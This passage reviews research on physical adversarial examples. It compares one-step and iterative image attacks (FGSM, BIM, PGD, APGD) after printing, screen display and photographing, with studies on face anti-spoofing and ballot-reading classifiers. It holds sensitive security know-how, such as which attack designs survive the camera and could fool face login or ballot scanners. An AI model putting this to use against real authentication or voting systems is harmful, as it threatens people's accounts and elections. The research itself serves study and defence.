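| 4/255 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% |

Selection helped FGSM greatly. At 16/255, about 95% of its selected examples still fooled the model when photographed. For the basic iterative method, selected examples were more fragile than random ones at every budget. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that photographing destroys.

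They also found it surprising that the iterative methods' overall success was lower on selected images. With the basic iterative method at 16/255, accuracy on photos was 60.0% for the selected images and 49.0% for the random ones. This comparison is misleading because the random set included many images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Relative to the clean photos, the attack lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on the selected images and 24 on the random ones.

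The selection also made FGSM look somewhat better than it is. One gradient step rarely produces a confident mistake, so the images on which it does are probably easy to misclassify. Consistent with this, the model misclassified 11–23% of the clean photos in FGSM's selected sets and only 6–11% in the basic iterative method's. That difference in clean error is too small to explain the 55-point gap in destruction rate at 16/255.

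### Why the iterative examples were more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues attribute the ranking to the subtler perturbations of iterative methods, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. To test the possible causes separately, they applied five simple transformations to adversarial versions of the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 16/255. FGSM examples were again the most robust, and least-likely-class examples were the least robust.

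Changing brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and less than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative examples. This fits the explanation, since brightness and contrast changes leave fine patterns in place while the other three disturb them. The ranking is therefore not limited to the physical domain, and a website that compresses every upload could weaken an iterative attack in the same way.

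A simpler explanation is that the iterative methods changed the images less. As in the transfer experiments, a pixel value that moved up in some steps and down in others could finish well within the limit on how much it was allowed to change, and Kurakin and colleagues observed that iterative examples did not always reach that limit.

The size of the pixel changes could explain the results on random images. At 16/255, the basic iterative method has a destruction rate of 40.4%, which is between FGSM's rates at 4/255 and 8/255. If the iterative method's changes averaged somewhere between 4 and 8 levels, which is plausible for a 20-step attack, the two attacks would be equally durable for changes of the same average size.

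The size of the changes can't easily explain the results for the selected images. On those images, the basic iterative method at 16/255 had a higher destruction rate than FGSM at 2/255. If size alone determined the destruction rate, the iterative method's changes would have to average less than 2 levels. But even if every value had moved up or down by one level at random for 20 steps, the root-mean-square change would have been √20, or about 4.5 levels. Unless most values kept reversing direction from one step to the next, some other property of the pattern must have made the confident iterative examples fragile.

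As with transfer, the number of steps can't fully explain the differences in destruction rate. The two iterative methods took the same number of steps, but their destruction rates on random images at 16/255 differed by 32 points, compared with 28 points between FGSM and the basic iterative method. Aiming at an unlikely class therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as iterating. The experiment did not include printed one-step least-likely-class examples, which would have separated the two effects.

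### A test with changes of similar size

Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019), in *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, came closer to controlling for size. They attacked a face login system whose anti-spoofing network tries to tell a live face from a picture of one. The attacker shows the camera an altered picture of an authorised user, hoping the network will accept it as live.

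In one study, researchers displayed altered versions of 160 face images of nine people on a monitor, instead of printing them, and photographed the screen with a phone. The test is demanding because photographing a screen adds the traces that the network has learned to detect.

They made two sets of examples for each attack, with total distortion roughly matched across attacks. The root-mean-square change was about 20–23 levels in one set and 12–14 in the other. The table gives the success rates. A file counted as a success if it fooled the anti-spoofing network, but for a photo of the screen, the system also had to find the face and recognise the right person.

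| Attack | Steps | Files, larger change | Screen photos, larger change | Files, smaller change | Screen photos, smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | 85% | 27.0% | 87.3% | 8.8% |
| Iterative gradient sign attack | Several | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 13.8% |
| Basic iterative method | Several | 100% | 42.2% | 100% | 28.5% |
| Gradient attack | One | 77.2% | 36.0% | 86.3% | 18.9% |
| Iterative gradient attack | Several | 100% | 39.5% | 100% | 27.4% |

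The gradient attack steps along the gradient, so it changes pixels more where the gradient is larger. Each iterative attack beat its one-step counterpart on the screen photos, the opposite of the 2016 result. The basic iterative method beat FGSM by 15 points for the larger changes (about three standard errors) and by 20 points for the smaller ones (about five). This is some evidence that the small size of the iterative changes contributed to FGSM's advantage in 2016, although the model, task and display all differed.

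The basic iterative method and the iterative gradient sign attack both repeat FGSM, but their success rates on screen photos differed by 10 to 15 points. The one-step gradient attack also beat the iterative gradient sign attack in both sets. Comparing only one method from each group can therefore mislead readers about how one-step and iterative attacks differ in general.

Designing an attack for the camera raised success far more than adding steps did. Zhang and colleagues built another attack using expectation over transformation, with 2,000 randomly altered versions of each image. With changes of about the same two sizes, it succeeded on 82.5% and 75% of the screen photos, compared with 42.2% and 28.5% for the best of the attacks not designed for the camera.

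### Six images with the camera in the loop

Xu and colleagues compared a one-step attack, FGSM, with an iterative attack, PGD, on printed images, with and without adapting the attacks to the camera. They printed six ImageNet photographs on a colour laser printer, took pictures of the page with a hand-held phone and attacked a ResNet-50 classifier. PGD used a random start and 12 steps of 1/255.

The adapted version computed each gradient from a real photo of the current printout, using the straight-through estimator. The table shows how many of the six images the model still classified correctly in the final photos. Without an attack, the model classified five correctly.

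| Budget | FGSM, unadapted | PGD, unadapted | FGSM with photos | PGD with photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacks did not use photos of the prints, the one-step attack and iterative PGD did about equally well on printed images. On the digital files, PGD made the model misclassify every image at every perturbation budget, usually after one or two steps. Further steps kept raising the loss on the files but did not make the printed versions reliably adversarial.

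When the attacks used photos of the printed images to compute gradients, PGD made the model misclassify every image at 4/255 and above, while FGSM needed 16/255. This suggests that the extra steps help more when each gradient reflects what the camera records. Without the photos, an attack's later steps refine the pattern for a digital file that the model will never receive.

Six images are far too few to establish this. At 4/255, the total difference between the adapted attacks is two images. If each of those had been equally likely to favour either attack, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both favoured PGD. The results at the four budgets also come from the same six images, so they are not independent. The test also could not reproduce or refute the 2016 ranking, because with six images a gap of 12.6 points is less than one image.

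The settings also put PGD at a disadvantage at the largest budget, 16/255. PGD started from a random point within that budget and took twelve steps of 1/255, which can bring only about three in eight pixel values to the limit they are moving towards. FGSM moves every pixel value to its limit in one step.

PGD also required far more printing than FGSM. Of the 113 printouts that Xu and colleagues made, eight were for FGSM and 104 were for PGD, which needed one for each starting point and one after each step. The last was a page of clean images. At 16/255, PGD could have stopped after five steps, when no image was still classified correctly. FGSM achieved the same result in one step, so it was clearly more efficient at that budget. With its additional printing, PGD caused two more misclassifications than FGSM at 4/255 and one more at 8/255.

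### Printed ballots

Two much larger studies printed only iterative attacks, so they provide no comparison with one-step attacks. They do test whether results on digital images predict results on printed images, which people assume whenever they choose an attack based on its digital results and then print it.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The imagined attacker compromises the company that prints the ballots and adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the classifier counts it as filled. None of the attacked models is used in real voting machines.

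They ran APGD against six models, printed 500 altered empty bubbles for each on an office laser printer and scanned the pages. At a max-norm budget of 16/255, which they judged imperceptible on paper, APGD had fooled all six models on every file. The scans gave a very different result:

- A linear classifier still misread every bubble, and a vision transformer called CaiT classified only 13.6% correctly.
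- Another transformer, Twins, classified 84.4% correctly, and a ResNet-20 classified 96.2%.
- The two remaining convolutional networks classified every bubble correctly.

A model's vulnerability to adversarial image files was a poor predictor of its vulnerability to printed ones. At 8/255, APGD fooled the ResNet-20 on every file and CaiT on none, but at 16/255 on printed images, CaiT was far more vulnerable than the ResNet-20.

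Part of the reason is that a laser printer can't print faint greys. It approximates them with patterns of black dots, which made the subtle changes darker and noisier. Mahmood and colleagues also passed every scan through a network trained to remove printing noise, but the attack's gradient calculation didn't include that network. An attacker who included it might do better.

Mahmood and colleagues calculate that an attack with a success rate of only 10% could change the winner of a hypothetical race with a 2-point margin, where 12% of voters leave the contest blank. They assume that the attacker alters every ballot and that 30% of voters resubmit a ballot the machine has flagged for having two marks.

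*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best attack on files is also the best on paper. The team printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot bubbles, 1,000 for each combination of six attacks, six budgets and four models. The attacks differed in the norm that limits the change. The table gives accuracy on files and then on scans for the three strongest attacks, at the budgets that a panel of six election security experts most often chose as imperceptible.

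| Model | Max-norm | L1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

An accuracy of 50% usually means that the attack flipped every bubble of one kind, such as all the empty ones, and none of the other. The ranking of the attacks reversed most clearly on VGG-16. The max-norm attack fooled it on every file but on no scan, while the L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, was the weakest of the three on files and the strongest on scans. On the other three models, the attacks were tied or nearly tied on files, so there was no clear ranking to reverse.

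The reversal on VGG-16 also depends on the budgets. Kamal and colleagues used one budget per attack for all models, and the L1 budget of 20 was well above the experts' average choice of 12.25. For VGG-16, the experts most often chose an L1 budget of 8 and a max-norm budget of 32/255. At those settings, accuracy on the scans was 94.4% under the L1 attack, 96.0% under the max-norm attack and 94.6% under the Euclidean attack. The max-norm and Euclidean attacks still lost the large lead they had on digital images, but the L1 attack was hardly better than either.

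The study also casts some doubt on the idea that an attack still works after printing if its pattern is preserved. Kamal and colleagues used three measures to compare each printed pattern with its digital original. Of the three attacks in the table, L1 had the least faithfully reproduced pattern on all three measures, yet it did best on three of the four models.

Perturbation size may again be part of the explanation. On a bubble image of 2,000 pixels, the max-norm budget of 16/255 allows a Euclidean length of at most 2.8, while the Euclidean attack was limited to 2. An L1 budget of 20 allows a length of up to 4.5 if the attack concentrates the change on 20 pixels.

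### Pooled success rates

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) pooled results from published attacks to help organisations estimate their risks. In its data, digital attacks had higher success rates than physical ones in every field where both existed. This agrees with the direct experiments, but the pooled gap doesn't measure how much printing reduces an attack's success.

Most digital and physical results come from different attacks on different models. Researchers often design physical attacks to work through a camera and allow them large, visible changes, while many digital attacks are limited to small changes. If the physical attacks had been held to the same limits, the gap in success might well have been wider.

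The records are also a selected sample, because Shapira and colleagues included only papers from high-impact journals and conferences, which are more likely to publish attacks that work. Such figures can be far from results on deployed systems. In the commercial traffic-sign test by Wang and colleagues, most published attacks had no effect. A language model extracted the records, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8 out of 1.
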